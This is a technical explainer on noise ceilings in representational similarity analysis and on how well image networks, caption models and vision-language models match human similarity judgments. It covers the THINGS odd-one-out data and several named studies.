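In general, the formula is R(k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of a single rating and R(k) is the reliability of the average of k ratings. It assumes that ratings of the same pair differ only by independent errors with equal variance.

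Correction for attenuation divides an observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. For the 12 people, the network's individual score of 0.45 corresponds to a correlation of 0.70 with the group average. The average has a reliability of 0.871, so the network's correlation with the shared part of the judgments is 0.70 / √0.871 = 0.75. By the same formula, the upper bound is too high because it equals the perfect model's score divided by √R(n), and the lower bound is too low because it equals that score multiplied by √R(n − 1).

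Tan and Deng applied both approaches to the same data. Their best model reached 51% of the noise ceiling's lower bound by one and explained 21% of the reliable variance by the other. The model's correlation with individuals averaged 0.098, against a lower bound of 0.193. Its correlation with the group average was 0.390. The two halves of the group correlated at 0.578, which implies a reliability of 0.732 for the whole group's average. Correcting for that reliability raises the model's correlation with the average to 0.456, and squaring this gives the 21%.

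Most of the difference between 51% and 46% comes from dividing by a lower bound. If the 61 people fit the simple case, a lower bound of 0.193 means a perfect model would score about 0.22, and 0.098 is 44% of 0.22.

The tutorial *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* warns that the split-half estimate of reliability used in the correction is biased in finite samples and performs poorly when the halves barely correlate. If the estimate is too low, the corrected correlation is too high and can even exceed 1. As a rough guide to how much data is enough, the tutorial mentions neuroscience experiments with hundreds of images and about 50 repetitions of each.

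A ceiling also depends on whether researchers correlate one person's repeated judgments, which gives a ceiling for predicting that person, or different people's judgments, which gives a ceiling for predicting what they share. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) notes that, in brain data, agreement between individuals is typically lower than the ceiling from repeated measurements of the same individual. Nili and colleagues' bounds treat all disagreement between people as noise, even if some of it reflects lasting differences in how they see the images.

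### When a model reaches the ceiling

If a model is not significantly below the noise ceiling, researchers cannot reject it with the data they have, as Schütt and colleagues note, and would need more data to find any remaining faults. This does not mean that the model is correct, particularly when it has only reached the lower bound.

With 12 people and an r of 0.36, a model at the lower bound of 0.557 correlates at 0.93 with the shared part of the judgments and accounts for 86% of its variance. With four people, a model at the lower bound of 0.475 accounts for only 63%, so it reaches the ceiling range while missing more than a third of the shared variance. Adding participants can change whether the same model reaches that range. The model that scored 0.557 would match the lower bound with 12 people but fall short of the 0.595 expected with 100.

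Adding participants narrows the range but doesn't raise the perfect model's score, which rises only if each person's judgments become more consistent. If all the disagreement in the simple case were random error, averaging two sets of judgments per person would raise r from 0.36 to 0.53 and the perfect model's score from 0.60 to 0.73. A network at 75% of the perfect score would rise from 0.45 to 0.55, so the gap between them would grow from 0.15 to 0.18, making the network's shortcomings easier to detect. Nili and colleagues therefore recommend improving the measurements when the best model has reached a ceiling far below 1, and improving the model when it hasn't reached the ceiling.

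Researchers normally need a significant result to make a claim, but a model counts as having reached the noise ceiling if a test finds no significant difference between its performance and the ceiling. Poor data make that outcome more likely. Correcting for multiple comparisons is normally the cautious choice, but here it would also make it easier for a model to pass, so Storrs and colleagues left these tests uncorrected in their 2021 study.

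Several different models can reach the same ceiling. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, two simple category models scored higher than the true model on Spearman's correlation, and all three fell within the ceiling range. With Kendall's tau-a, only the true model did. The Spearman ceiling did not show that the category models were wrong, because it was calculated with the same correlation that gave them higher scores.

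The choice of images can have a similar effect. If a set contains only cats and trucks, most of the shared variance may come from the difference between the two groups. A model that separates cats from trucks could then come close to the ceiling without capturing how people compare one cat with another.

### When a model falls short

A score reliably below the lower bound means the participants share some structure that the model does not predict. Random disagreement among participants can't explain this gap, because the ceiling already allows for it. The network may lack a feature that people use, or it may have the feature but give it too little weight in the distances.

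Participants' data may also agree for reasons unrelated to how the images look. Tan and Deng found such a case in their recordings. Every participant had seen the same half of the scenes in one block and the other half in another, and the signals differed between blocks. A matrix that recorded only which block each scene belonged to reached 78% of the lower bound. Removing the average difference between the blocks reduced the bound from 0.281 to 0.193 and the block matrix's correlation from 0.22 to about zero.

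Similarity judgments could have the same problem if, for example, everyone saw the images in the same order and became less careful toward the end. The resulting agreement would raise the ceiling, but a network that processes each image in isolation could not predict that agreement. Randomizing the order separately for each participant prevents this error.

### Why fitted models need their own ceiling

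A noise ceiling is a fair standard only if it comes from the same kind of comparison as the model's score. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, the 2014 comparison of networks with human inferior temporal cortex, is the best-known case in which the two comparisons differed. None of the network's layers reached the ceiling. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte then trained three classifiers on the features of layer 7 to separate animate from inanimate things, faces from other images, and bodies from other images. A weighted combination of these classifiers and the network's layers exceeded the ceiling's lower bound, and they concluded that this combination "fully explained" their data.

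Six years later, Storrs, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Noise ceiling on the crossvalidated performance of reweighted models of representational dissimilarity*, reported an error in the original analysis. That analysis had averaged the human data across participants before comparing them with the models, to match the treatment of the macaque data. But the ceiling described variation between individual participants, so it did not limit the models' scores on the averaged data.

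In the simple case, with 12 people and an r of 0.36, the ceiling for individual scores runs from 0.557 to 0.643, while a perfect model would correlate at 0.93 with the group average. A model that correlates at 0.65 with the group average has therefore reached only 70% of the relevant limit, though it would appear to exceed the ceiling for individual scores.

With a suitable ceiling, the best model in the 2014 study no longer reached the lower bound, but the shortfall was not statistically significant. According to the 2020 correction, the claim of a full explanation was overstated, and the paper's other claims are unchanged. Given the corrected result, the model could capture everything the participants share or miss part of it.

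The method that Storrs and colleagues used in 2021 shows how to calculate the ceiling alongside a fitted model. They had brain scans from 24 people who viewed 62 images. The procedure was as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the participants and images, allowing repeats.
2. Set aside 12 images and five participants for testing.
3. Average the remaining participants' matrices for the remaining images, and fit the network's weights to this average.
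4. Use the weights to predict the dissimilarities among the test images, and correlate the predictions with each test participant's matrix.
5. For the upper bound, correlate each test participant's matrix for the test images with the mean matrix of all the participants.
6. For the lower bound, correlate it with the mean matrix of the training participants only.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for 200 random divisions and average the results, then repeat everything for 1,000 random samples.

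The scores and the bounds then refer to the same people and image pairs. This matters because 12 images have only 66 pairs, compared with 1,891 for the full set, and people may agree more about some groups of pairs than others.

Even the lower bound of the noise ceiling is a demanding standard for a fitted network. It measures how well the training participants' average responses to the test images predict new people's responses to those same images. The network's weights are fitted only to other images, so the network has to generalize to new images as well as new people. A network with exactly the right features could fall short of the lower bound because there were too few images to estimate its weights well.

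In *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019) call the usual limit for models that predict brain activity directly a "test-data-noise ceiling", because it accounts for noise in the test data but assumes unlimited training data. A more realistic ceiling would also account for the size of the training set and the fitting method, but they knew of no proposal for one.

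Choosing the most predictive layer is a much milder form of fitting, since the face networks of Guo and colleagues offer only 16 options. Their leave-one-participant-out scores are well suited to comparison with the lower bound of the noise ceiling, because both use 11 people's judgments to predict the twelfth person's for the same images.

### Variation between training runs

The standard noise ceiling accounts for variability in human judgments but not in networks. Tan and Deng correct only for the unreliability of the human data because a trained network usually gives the same output each time it receives the same image. But training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design and training images can end up with noticeably different representations.

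Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Accounting for the reliability of deep neural networks in representational modeling*, propose including this variation in the ceiling. Their "integrated reliability" is

√(rₓₓ × rᵧᵧ)

where rₓₓ is the correlation between representations from different training runs and rᵧᵧ is the reliability of the human data. If two people's judgments correlate at 0.36 and the distances from two training runs correlate at 0.81, the limit for individual scores is √(0.81 × 0.36), or 0.54, instead of 0.60. A score of 0.45 would then be 83% of the limit instead of 75%.

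They tested the measure on simulated networks and brains whose true similarity they had set. When the networks and brains truly differed, the observed correlations stayed below the integrated reliability, even for highly reliable features. When the correlations reached the integrated reliability, it was impossible to tell from the data whether a network was wrong or merely inconsistent between runs. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *How to estimate noise ceilings for computational models of visual cortex*, describe a combined ceiling that also covers variation between repeated measurements and between people. They report that the networks' own variation is an important limit on how well the networks explain brain activity.

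A ceiling that allows for unreliable networks doesn't remove the gap, however. Chen and Bonner also compared real image networks from different training runs with brain scans. The networks and the brains each had many reliable features that the other did not share, especially among those that contributed less to the overall variation in responses.

The combined ceiling is appropriate for claims about a training task or a network design, because variation between runs is then noise and a single run may be unrepresentative. That variation is irrelevant to claims about a particular trained network, such as one that a developer wants to use in place of human ratings, because users will encounter the same network's errors every time. Researchers can also reduce this variation by averaging the distances from several runs. With five runs that correlate at 0.81 with each other, the reliability of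 the average is 0.955, and the limit in the example rises from 0.54 to 0.59.

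## Laboratory experiments in which everyone judges the same images

When every participant judges the same images, researchers can compare a network with each person separately, calculate the noise ceiling from those same people, and test whether the network falls short consistently from one person to the next. However, these experiments can use only a small set of images. In an hour of multi-arrangement, a person can cover roughly 92 images (4,186 pairs), whereas the crowdsourced THINGS judgments cover 1,854 kinds of object. With so few images, the choice of images strongly affects which models do well.

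### Object photographs and category labels

In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (2017), Jozwik and colleagues used judgments from 16 people, who arranged 92 photographs of people, animals, natural objects and artificial objects, all cut out and placed on a gray background. The instructions didn't specify which properties to consider. Afterwards, 15 of the 16 reported that they had arranged the images by category, and most said they had used shape and color within a category.

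The researchers tested all eight layers of AlexNet and all 16 of VGG-16. No layer of either network reached the noise ceiling, with or without its features reweighted to fit the judgments. After reweighting, the last layer of each network, which produces scores for 1,000 object categories, matched people's judgments significantly better than any earlier layer.

VGG-16 did no better than AlexNet, although it is a much better classifier. With five guesses per photograph, VGG-16 misses the right answer 7.4% of the time and AlexNet 15.4%. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths had found that VGG-16 did better than AlexNet on photographs of animals in natural settings. Jozwik and colleagues suggest that the plain backgrounds in their own images may explain the difference between the two studies, because AlexNet retains more irrelevant background information, which does no harm when the background is blank.

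The researchers also built models from verbal labels. Fifteen other people listed visual features (such as "eye" or "red") and categories (such as "animal" or "face") for the images, and 14 more judged which labels applied to which image. Merging labels that nearly always occurred together left 120 features and 114 categories. The researchers turned each label into a matrix in which two images differ if the label applies to only one of them. They then weighted these matrices to fit the similarity judgments, as they had done with the network features.

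The last layer of AlexNet outperformed all the feature models, and the last layer of VGG-16 outperformed all but the one that combined every feature. But all the category models except one outperformed every layer of both networks and came very close to the ceiling. The exception used narrow categories such as "great dane", which distinguish very few of the pairs. Adding the last layer of either network to the full category model didn't improve it, so the researchers found no sign that the networks captured anything about similarity beyond what the category labels did.

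This doesn't make the category model a better theory of vision. People supplied the labels, so the model doesn't explain the hard part of the problem, getting from pixels to categories. The comparison may also have favored the labels slightly, since 114 weights are easier to estimate than the 1,000 in a network's last layer. Still, it showed that these early networks gave too little weight to the broad distinctions that matter to people, such as the one between living and artificial things.

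### How far broad categories can carry a score

How much a network gains just by telling cats from trucks depends on the mix of images. Suppose a person always judges two images from the same category to be more alike than two images from different categories. A model does the same, but it orders the same-category pairs at random among themselves, and likewise the mixed pairs. If a fraction p of all pairs are same-category pairs, the expected Spearman correlation is approximately

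3p(1 − p)

This is because the average ranks of same-category and mixed pairs always differ by N/2, where N is the number of pairs. This difference accounts for p(1 − p)N²/4 of the ranks' total variance, which is about N²/12.

| Image set | Same-category pairs | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 92 images in two equal categories | 49% | 0.75 |
| 92 images in four equal categories | 24% | 0.55 |
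| 25 images in five equal categories | 17% | 0.42 |

A model could therefore reach 0.75 without any information about which dogs look alike. The effect is smaller in practice because real people don't separate categories so strictly. Still, a high score on a mixed set is weak evidence that a network captures finer distinctions.

One solution is to use images from a single category. For *Predicting human perceptual similarity and memory false alarms*, a 2024 conference report, Kurilenko, Le and colleagues asked people to arrange images by visual similarity. A group of 45 people arranged 25 images, five from each of five categories, and a separate group of 54 arranged 30 images that all came from a category called "space".

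DINOv2, a network that learns from images without labels, was the best model on both sets. It significantly outperformed AlexNet, VGG-16 and CLIP, which learns to match images with text. Its lead on the space images can't come from separating categories. On the mixed images, DINOv2 and CLIP both beat a model that recorded only whether two images shared a category. This is compatible with the 2017 result, because the earlier category models combined many labels and had weights fitted to the judgments.

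DINOv2 was also the only model not significantly below the lower bound of the noise ceiling on either set. For the mixed images, however, this depends on a correction for multiple comparisons. The p-value was 0.00135, just above the corrected threshold of 0.00125 (0.05 divided by 40). Without the correction, the shortfall would have been clearly significant. The result for the space images is more convincing, with a p-value of 0.197, but it covers only 435 pairs from one kind of scene.

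Averaging over categories can also hide how well a model predicts individual pairs. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked models that process both images and text to rate the similarity of 360 photographs of rocks, 12 for each of 30 rock types. When the researchers averaged the ratings for each combination of rock types, most models' ratings correlated strongly with people's, but the correlations for individual pairs of photographs were modest.

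Sanders and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the human data, since most pairs had only one or two human ratings, while an average for two different rock types covers 144 pairs. Their separate experiment on how people classified rocks supports this explanation, because similarity ratings from two of the models, GPT-4o and Llama 4, predicted those classifications better than the human ratings did. But they don't report a noise ceiling for individual pairs, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from noise and how much from real differences between the models and people.

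Overall accuracy can inflate a score in much the same way as categories can. *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared people and networks on a task with right and wrong answers. The noise ceiling was 0.96, the average cosine similarity between one participant's pattern of correct answers and the other participants' average accuracy on each trial. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, scored 0.85.

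But people were right 89% of the time and these networks only 70%. If right answers count as 1 and wrong ones as 0, a network with 70% accuracy can score up to √0.70, or 0.84, even if its errors are unrelated to people's. For a person with 89% accuracy, the equivalent figure is 0.94. Most of the gap is therefore probably due to the networks making more errors, and the scores are little help in judging whether the same trials are difficult for networks and people.

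### Sixteen models of the same faces

Faces all belong to one category, but large differences in how much they vary can have a similar effect. For their 2022 experiment, Jozwik and colleagues generated faces with the Basel Face Model, a statistical model based on three-dimensional scans of 200 adults. It represents each face as a point in a 398-dimensional space centered on the average face. They combined eight distances from the average face with eight angles between faces to get 232 pairs, ranging from identical faces to faces on opposite sides of the average.

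The researchers compared their 26 participants' judgments with 16 models, which included raw pixels, the positions of facial features, distances in the Basel Face Model itself, and networks trained on faces or on objects. A network trained to identify people from photographs matched the judgments best, but it was not significantly better than an older statistical model of facial shape and texture. An object classifier also did well, as did GIST, a simple summary of an image's contrast at different scales and orientations.

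Models can have equal scores and still make different predictions. Two models that each correlate at 0.90 with the same judgments can correlate with each other at anything from 0.62 (2 × 0.90² − 1, when they err in opposite directions) to 1. Correlations between the predictions of the 16 face models averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.41 to 0.99.

A weighted combination of all 16 models predicted the judgments no better than the best single model, and each model explained very little variance that the others did not. The good models therefore explained mostly the same variance. Part of it probably came from the size of the difference between two faces, because faces that are far apart in the Basel Face Model also tend to differ more in their pixels, their features and the responses they produce in a network.

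All the faces looked straight ahead under the same lighting. Jozwik and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to reject models that work from the image. If one head were turned, two views of the same person could differ greatly in their pixels. Guo and colleagues later tested turned heads as well.

Six months after the original experiment, 15 of the participants judged 232 new pairs, with different faces but the same distances and angles. The models ranked in a similar order, which suggests that a few hundred pairs can distinguish good models from bad ones. But this time most models reached the noise ceiling. Jozwik and colleagues think this was probably because the data were noisier, with fewer participants and one session instead of two.

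However, agreement between people barely changed, with their average correlation falling from 0.80 to 0.79. By the formulas for the simple case, this change and the smaller group together would lower the ceiling's lower bound only from 0.890 to 0.881. The smaller group affects statistical tests more. If people vary as much as before, reducing their number from 26 to 15 makes the standard error of the average shortfall 32% larger, so a gap must also be about a third larger to be significant. Another possible explanation is that the models predicted the new faces better. Neither explanation means that most of the models were complete, since models that make different predictions can't all be right.

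### Natural scenes and their captions

Several recent studies use the same 100 photographs of everyday scenes from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain scans. The eight people scanned also arranged these photographs by similarity. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, compared the arrangements with image networks and with written descriptions. Vision-language models wrote a caption for each photograph, and language models trained only on text turned the caption into a list of numbers.

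The best caption representations matched the judgments better than every image network in the study, including DINOv2 and CLIP, and one came close to the lower bound of the noise ceiling. This resembles the success of category labels in 2017, because captions also name the contents of a scene and omit much of its appearance. But here a model generated the captions from the photographs, and they generally worked better than captions written by crowdworkers. Current models can therefore extract the relevant information from an image, even though plain distances in the layers of an image network don't reflect it as well.

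The study probably overestimates the scores somewhat, because it chose the best layer for each participant using the same judgments it then used to score that layer. This may have favored the captions, since one of the language models has at least 46 layers, while the researchers tested only six stages of ResNet-50, one of the image networks.

The choice of scenes may also have favored the captions. An algorithm selected the 100 photographs to cover as wide a range of meanings as possible, measuring meaning by the numbers a language model assigned to their captions (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2026, *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*). The photographs therefore differ especially in ways that language models represent well.

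Simkova and colleagues collected new judgments of these scenes from 63 people, who arranged the photographs and their captions separately. They also compared two networks with the same design and training images. The one trained to predict a language model's representation of the caption agreed with people better than the one trained to predict category labels, and better than DINOv2. Kurilenko and colleagues had asked specifically about visual similarity, while Simkova and colleagues asked about similarity in general, which may have led people to pay more attention to what the scenes were about. The two studies also used different images, so they don't establish which type of training is better overall.

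Simkova and colleagues don't give a noise ceiling for the networks, but their results make it possible to estimate one. The average arrangements of photographs and captions correlated at 0.781. Individual arrangements of photographs and captions correlated at only 0.161. If people agree equally well about photographs and captions, the ratio of these figures, 0.206, equals (1 + 62r)/63 in the simple case, where r is the correlation between two people's arrangements of the same material. This gives an r of about 0.19. (The true value for photographs is probably a little higher, since people agreed more about photographs than captions.)

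An r of 0.19 implies very different ceiling ranges for the two groups.

| Participants | Lower bound | Perfect model | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.344 | 0.436 | 0.540 |
| 63 | 0.422 | 0.436 | 0.450 |

A model with a score of 0.35 would be within the ceiling range for eight people but well below it for 63, and would account for only about 64% of the variance in the shared part of the judgments. A caption model that approaches the lower bound for eight people may therefore still leave more than a third of that variance unexplained. The upper bound for eight people is even less informative. By the rule that Tan and Deng confirmed in their brain recordings, it would be about 1/√8, or 0.354, if the participants had nothing in common.

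Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments*, tested DreamSim, a network trained to reproduce people's similarity judgments, on the same eight people. Its correlation with their judgments averaged 0.245 before any adjustment to the individual. If these eight people agree with each other as much as the estimate suggests, this correlation is 71% of the lower bound but only 56% of a perfect model's score, so about two-thirds of the shared variance remains unexplained.

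## Crowdsourced odd-one-out judgments and surveys of existing networks

The THINGS judgments cover far more kinds of object than a laboratory experiment can, but they provide much less information about each participant. Surveys that score many existing networks often use these judgments as a test because the dataset is so large.

### 4.7 million choices and 66 dimensions

THINGS is a collection of 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, chosen to represent the nameable objects of American English. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) collected similarity judgments for one photograph of each kind from 12,340 participants, who made about 380 choices each. According to *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, the participants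 were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, and those who gave their age were 37 on average.

The 1,854 images form 1.06 billion possible triples, so the 4.7 million choices cover less than half a percent of them. But each triple contains three pairs, so the 1.7 million pairs came up about eight times each on average, usually with a different third image. Because the third images varied widely, the judgments average over many contexts.

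Eight choices are too few to estimate a pair's similarity well, so Hebart and colleagues fitted a model that pools all the choices. It represents each image as a list of non-negative numbers, one per dimension, and treats the inner product of two lists as the similarity of the two images. The fitting makes the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that pushes most of the numbers toward zero. An earlier set of 1.46 million choices produced 49 dimensions, and the full set produced 66, about as many as the researchers had predicted from smaller samples.

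Because the numbers can't be negative, a dimension can only add to the similarity of two images, which makes it easier to interpret. Some dimensions correspond to kinds of object, such as animals, and others to appearance, such as being colorful. With the additional data, the newer model separated some properties that the earlier model had combined, such as being a plant and being green.

The 66-dimensional model correctly predicts 64.1% of choices it was not fitted to, about the same as the earlier model's 64.6%. The larger dataset helped more with fine distinctions, improving predictions for seven of eight existing sets of similarity ratings within single categories, such as animals or vehicles. However, the model only summarizes human judgments of 1,854 particular photographs. It can't process a new photograph and isn't a theory of vision.

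### From three similarities to one choice

A network's choice is the image outside its most similar pair. Here is an invented example for a cat, a dog and a candelabra.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Odd one out if this pair is the most similar | Predicted share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 0.62 | Candelabra | 82% |
| Dog, candelabra | 0.20 | Cat | 10% |
| Cat, candelabra | 0.15 | Dog | 8% |

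The last column comes from the softmax rule, which converts similarities into probabilities:

p(a is the odd one out) = exp(s_bc / T) / (exp(s_ab / T) + exp(s_ac / T) + exp(s_bc / T))

Here s_bc is the similarity of images b and c, and T is a "temperature" that sets how random the choices are (0.2 in the example). Fitting a model to the judgments requires these probabilities. The accuracy score uses only the most probable choice, which doesn't depend on T, so the score would be the same whether the cat and dog were the most similar pair by a small margin or a large one.

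The choice of similarity measure can affect the result considerably. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023) used cosine similarity and reported 52.8% accuracy for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) used the inner product and reported 47.8% for the same network. Both used the network's final image representation, so the similarity measure probably explains most of the difference. This difference of about five percentage points is larger than the gap between many pairs of networks within either study.

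### A ceiling of 67.8%

People often disagree about triples without an obvious answer, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. To estimate how much this limits a model, about 30 people judged the same 1,000 triples. Avitan and Golan calculated the ceiling from their answers as follows:

1. Remove one person's answer to a triple.
2. Find the most common answer among the others.
3. Record whether it matches the removed answer, giving partial credit for ties.
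4. Repeat for every person and triple, and average the results.

The most common answer among the other 29 people matched the removed answer 67.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Like the lower bound for correlations, this figure tends to be a slight underestimate, because the most common answer among 29 people is not always the most common in the population. Suppose 30 people split 12, 11 and 7. Removing one of the 12 creates a tie, which earns half credit, and removing anyone else gives a wrong prediction. The triple scores 6/30, or 20%, but always giving the most common answer would match 40% of these people. When the most common answer has a large lead, the two figures are the same.

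Dividing a model's accuracy by the ceiling makes weak models look good, because guessing alone reaches 49% of it. Subtracting chance from both numbers avoids this:

(accuracy − 33.3) / (67.8 − 33.3)

| Accuracy | Share of the ceiling | Share after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% (guessing) | 49% | 0% |
| 45% | 66% | 34% |
| 60% | 88% | 77% |
| 64.1% (66-dimensional model) | 95% | 89% |

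A model with 60% accuracy performs like one that gives the best possible answer 77% of the time and guesses the rest of the time. Other estimates of the noise ceiling range from 67.2% to 68.9%, and using them instead gives figures between 75% and 79%. Each estimate has an uncertainty of about one percentage point.

Many datasets have only one answer for each triple, which makes a ceiling harder to estimate. Born and colleagues grouped triples that showed the same classes of object and averaged the share of people in each group who gave the most common answer. This estimate is too high if the groups are small. If two people guess at random, the most common answer gets an average of 67% of their votes, although the true ceiling is 33%. Combining different photographs lowers the estimate, since the best answer may differ from one set of photographs to the next.

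### Better classifiers were not more human-like

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested nearly 80 networks on an earlier release of 1.46 million THINGS choices. Without being fitted to these choices, the networks matched between 37.0% and 53.9% of them, which is about 11% to 60% of the gap between chance and the noise ceiling. The correlation between this score and ImageNet classification accuracy was only 0.099. For example, AlexNet classified 56.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly and matched 50.5% of people's choices, while EfficientNet B4 classified 83.4% correctly and matched only 38.5%.

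Some of the networks differed mainly in one respect, which allowed more controlled comparisons.

| What varied | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: 16 networks with the same training objective | 71.7–80.8% | 50.4–51.7% |
| Training objective: 10 versions of ResNet-50 | 76.9–78.2% | 41.0–52.8% |
| Method of learning without labels: 7 versions of ResNet-50 | 48.6–74.9% | 39.6–47.9% |

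Odd-one-out accuracy varied with the training objective, the formula for the error that training tries to reduce. ResNet-50 scored 50.9% with softmax cross-entropy, the usual objective for classifiers, which requires the category probabilities to sum to 1. It scored 44.7% when each category was treated as a separate yes-or-no question, and 41.0% when training penalized squared errors. All three versions classified images almost equally well. Among methods that learn without labels, the two that push different images apart in the representation (SimCLR and MoCo) scored over 47%. Three that only bring altered copies of the same image together or group similar images scored about 42%.

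Muttenthaler and colleagues also concluded that training data mattered much more than scale or architecture, but the unfitted scores only partly support this. Four vision transformers scored 4 to 7 percentage points higher when trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 categories, than when trained on the usual 1,000-category ImageNet. However, training on Ecoset, a dataset designed to produce more human-like networks, gave slightly lower scores than training on ImageNet for all three architectures tested. Models trained on images and text scored between 43.6% and 52.8%, no better than many ordinary classifiers. Their advantage became clear only after the researchers fitted a linear transformation to the human choices.

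The average also doesn't show which triples a network gets wrong. ImageNet classifiers made many errors even on triples for which a model of the human judgments predicted near-unanimous answers. The image–text models and the highest-scoring network, a very large classifier called ViT-G/14, made almost none on these triples, so their errors must be mainly on triples that people find less clear-cut.

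*The challenge of representation learning* (Günther, Marelli and Petilli, 2023) found a similar lack of progress with a different task. The study compared similarity ratings for 3,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs, with 30 observations per pair, to the cosine similarities in every convolutional and fully connected layer of 26 classifiers. The best match was a layer of GoogLeNet, a 2015 network with 66.3% classification accuracy, at a Spearman correlation of 0.774. Networks with accuracies near 80% did no better.

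The researchers chose each network's best layer using the same data they used to score it. This should favor networks with more layers, so it can't explain why GoogLeNet and the eight-layer VGG-M networks did so well against much deeper ones. Günther and colleagues speculate that classification training may put too much weight on fine details, because it penalizes mistaking one salamander species for another as much as mistaking a salamander for a toaster, whereas people's judgments depend more on overall resemblance.

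### Do newer networks do better?

These two studies cover networks from roughly 2012 to 2022. Later surveys include stronger networks, but newer networks are not consistently closer to human judgments. In Avitan and Golan's comparison of 20 networks, a vision transformer trained to classify images had the best unfitted score, 53.7%. DINOv2 scored 41.3%, lower than VGG-19, a classifier from 2014, which scored 46.8%.

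This is surprising because DINOv2 was the best model in the laboratory study by Kurilenko and colleagues. The task may be part of the explanation. That study asked specifically about visual similarity, whereas people can often judge THINGS triples by category or use, because every triple shows three different kinds of object. The two studies also scored the network differently. A linear fit raised DINOv2's accuracy to 56.5%, so the network evidently contains much of the relevant information, but its unadjusted similarities give that information too little weight.

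In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked what 162 vision networks have in common. They reduced each network's similarities among 22,248 THINGS photographs to 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other networks. Dimensions that many networks shared tended to group objects by kind. Human raters found no clear meaning in 78% of the least shared dimensions.

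The more widely shared dimensions also matched human judgments better. Odd-one-out accuracy averaged 42% using only the more widely shared half of each network's dimensions, and 37% using the other half. After subtracting chance, these are 25% and 11% of the ceiling. Networks whose dimensions were more widely shared also predicted human choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. However, 25 of the 162 networks came from a project that trained the same design on narrow tasks such as removing noise from images. Their dimensions were much less widely shared than average, and these networks may account for part of the correlation.

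How widely a network's dimensions were shared was almost uncorrelated with its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) or its number of parameters (0.08), the values set by training. This resembles the earlier finding about scale, but it doesn't directly show how size relates to human judgments. If one quantity correlates at 0.76 with a second and 0.08 with a third, the correlation between the second and third can be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.71.

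*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) also linked agreement with people to features that people can understand. Participants tried to describe features of six vision transformers or locate them in new images. The networks with more understandable features agreed better with human judgments of broad categories, but not of fine visual detail. Performance on other tasks did not predict how understandable the features were. With only six networks, a single unusual one could strongly affect these correlations.

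### Asking for a rating in words

Vision-language models allow a different test, because researchers can give them much the same instructions as human participants. Sanders and colleagues showed several such models all 64,620 pairs of their rock photographs and asked only for a similarity rating from 1 to 9 for each pair. For GPT-4o, they averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. For example, probabilities of 60% for 3, 30% for 4 and 10% for 5 give a rating of 3.5. This average captures finer differences and produces fewer ties than a single whole number, but they could get only whole numbers from the other models.

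When averaged by rock type, these ratings generally agreed with people's better than distances in CLIP-style image encoders did, and distances in ordinary classifiers agreed least. To see where the models differed, the researchers used the similarities to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space, which they rotated to match one derived from human ratings. All the model types they examined closely captured how light or dark the rocks were, but red–green hue was much harder to capture. On that dimension, the correlation with people was 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.32 for GPT-4o, but only 0.09 for a CLIP-style encoder and 0.01 for ResNet-50. Allowing GPT-4o's space ten dimensions raised its correlation to 0.80, although extra dimensions also make a good match easier to find.

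A similarity rating that a model gives in words is the output of the whole system, which has to interpret the request, compare two images and choose a number. Researchers don't need to select a layer or a distance measure, and the model can weight features differently for different pairs, as people may do. It can also use knowledge from text, such as what kinds of rock the photographs show or how people usually describe them. A human-like rating therefore doesn't imply that any layer arranges the images as people do.

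The wording of the prompt also affects the ratings. GPT-4o's ratings were lower than people's overall, so Sanders and colleagues tried a second prompt that encouraged it to use the middle of the scale. The ratings rose, but those from the two prompts correlated at 0.92. Such a change would affect any comparison of the ratings' actual values but leave rank correlations largely unchanged.

A model can also give poor answers even when its representations are good. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on four tasks, including odd-one-out choices for THINGS objects. They used cosine similarity for 15 image encoders and text answers for 30 vision-language models. None of the seven small open models (8 billion parameters or fewer) beat a strategy of guessing by position. One of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B, uses a CLIP encoder, and CLIP was the best encoder on this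 task, so useful information was apparently lost between the encoder and the answer. The task was also harder for the models that answered in text, because they had to match numbered options to pictures in one combined image, while the encoders received each picture separately.

Larger commercial models did much better. Ten of the 23 that Athreya and Malladi tested beat the best encoder on the THINGS task, although the confidence intervals of individual models overlapped. The models' scores are not comparable with the 67.8% ceiling, because they were scored against the most common human choice. Athreya and Malladi cite a reference figure of 86.3%, which is how often the same person repeated a choice when shown the same triple again shortly afterwards.

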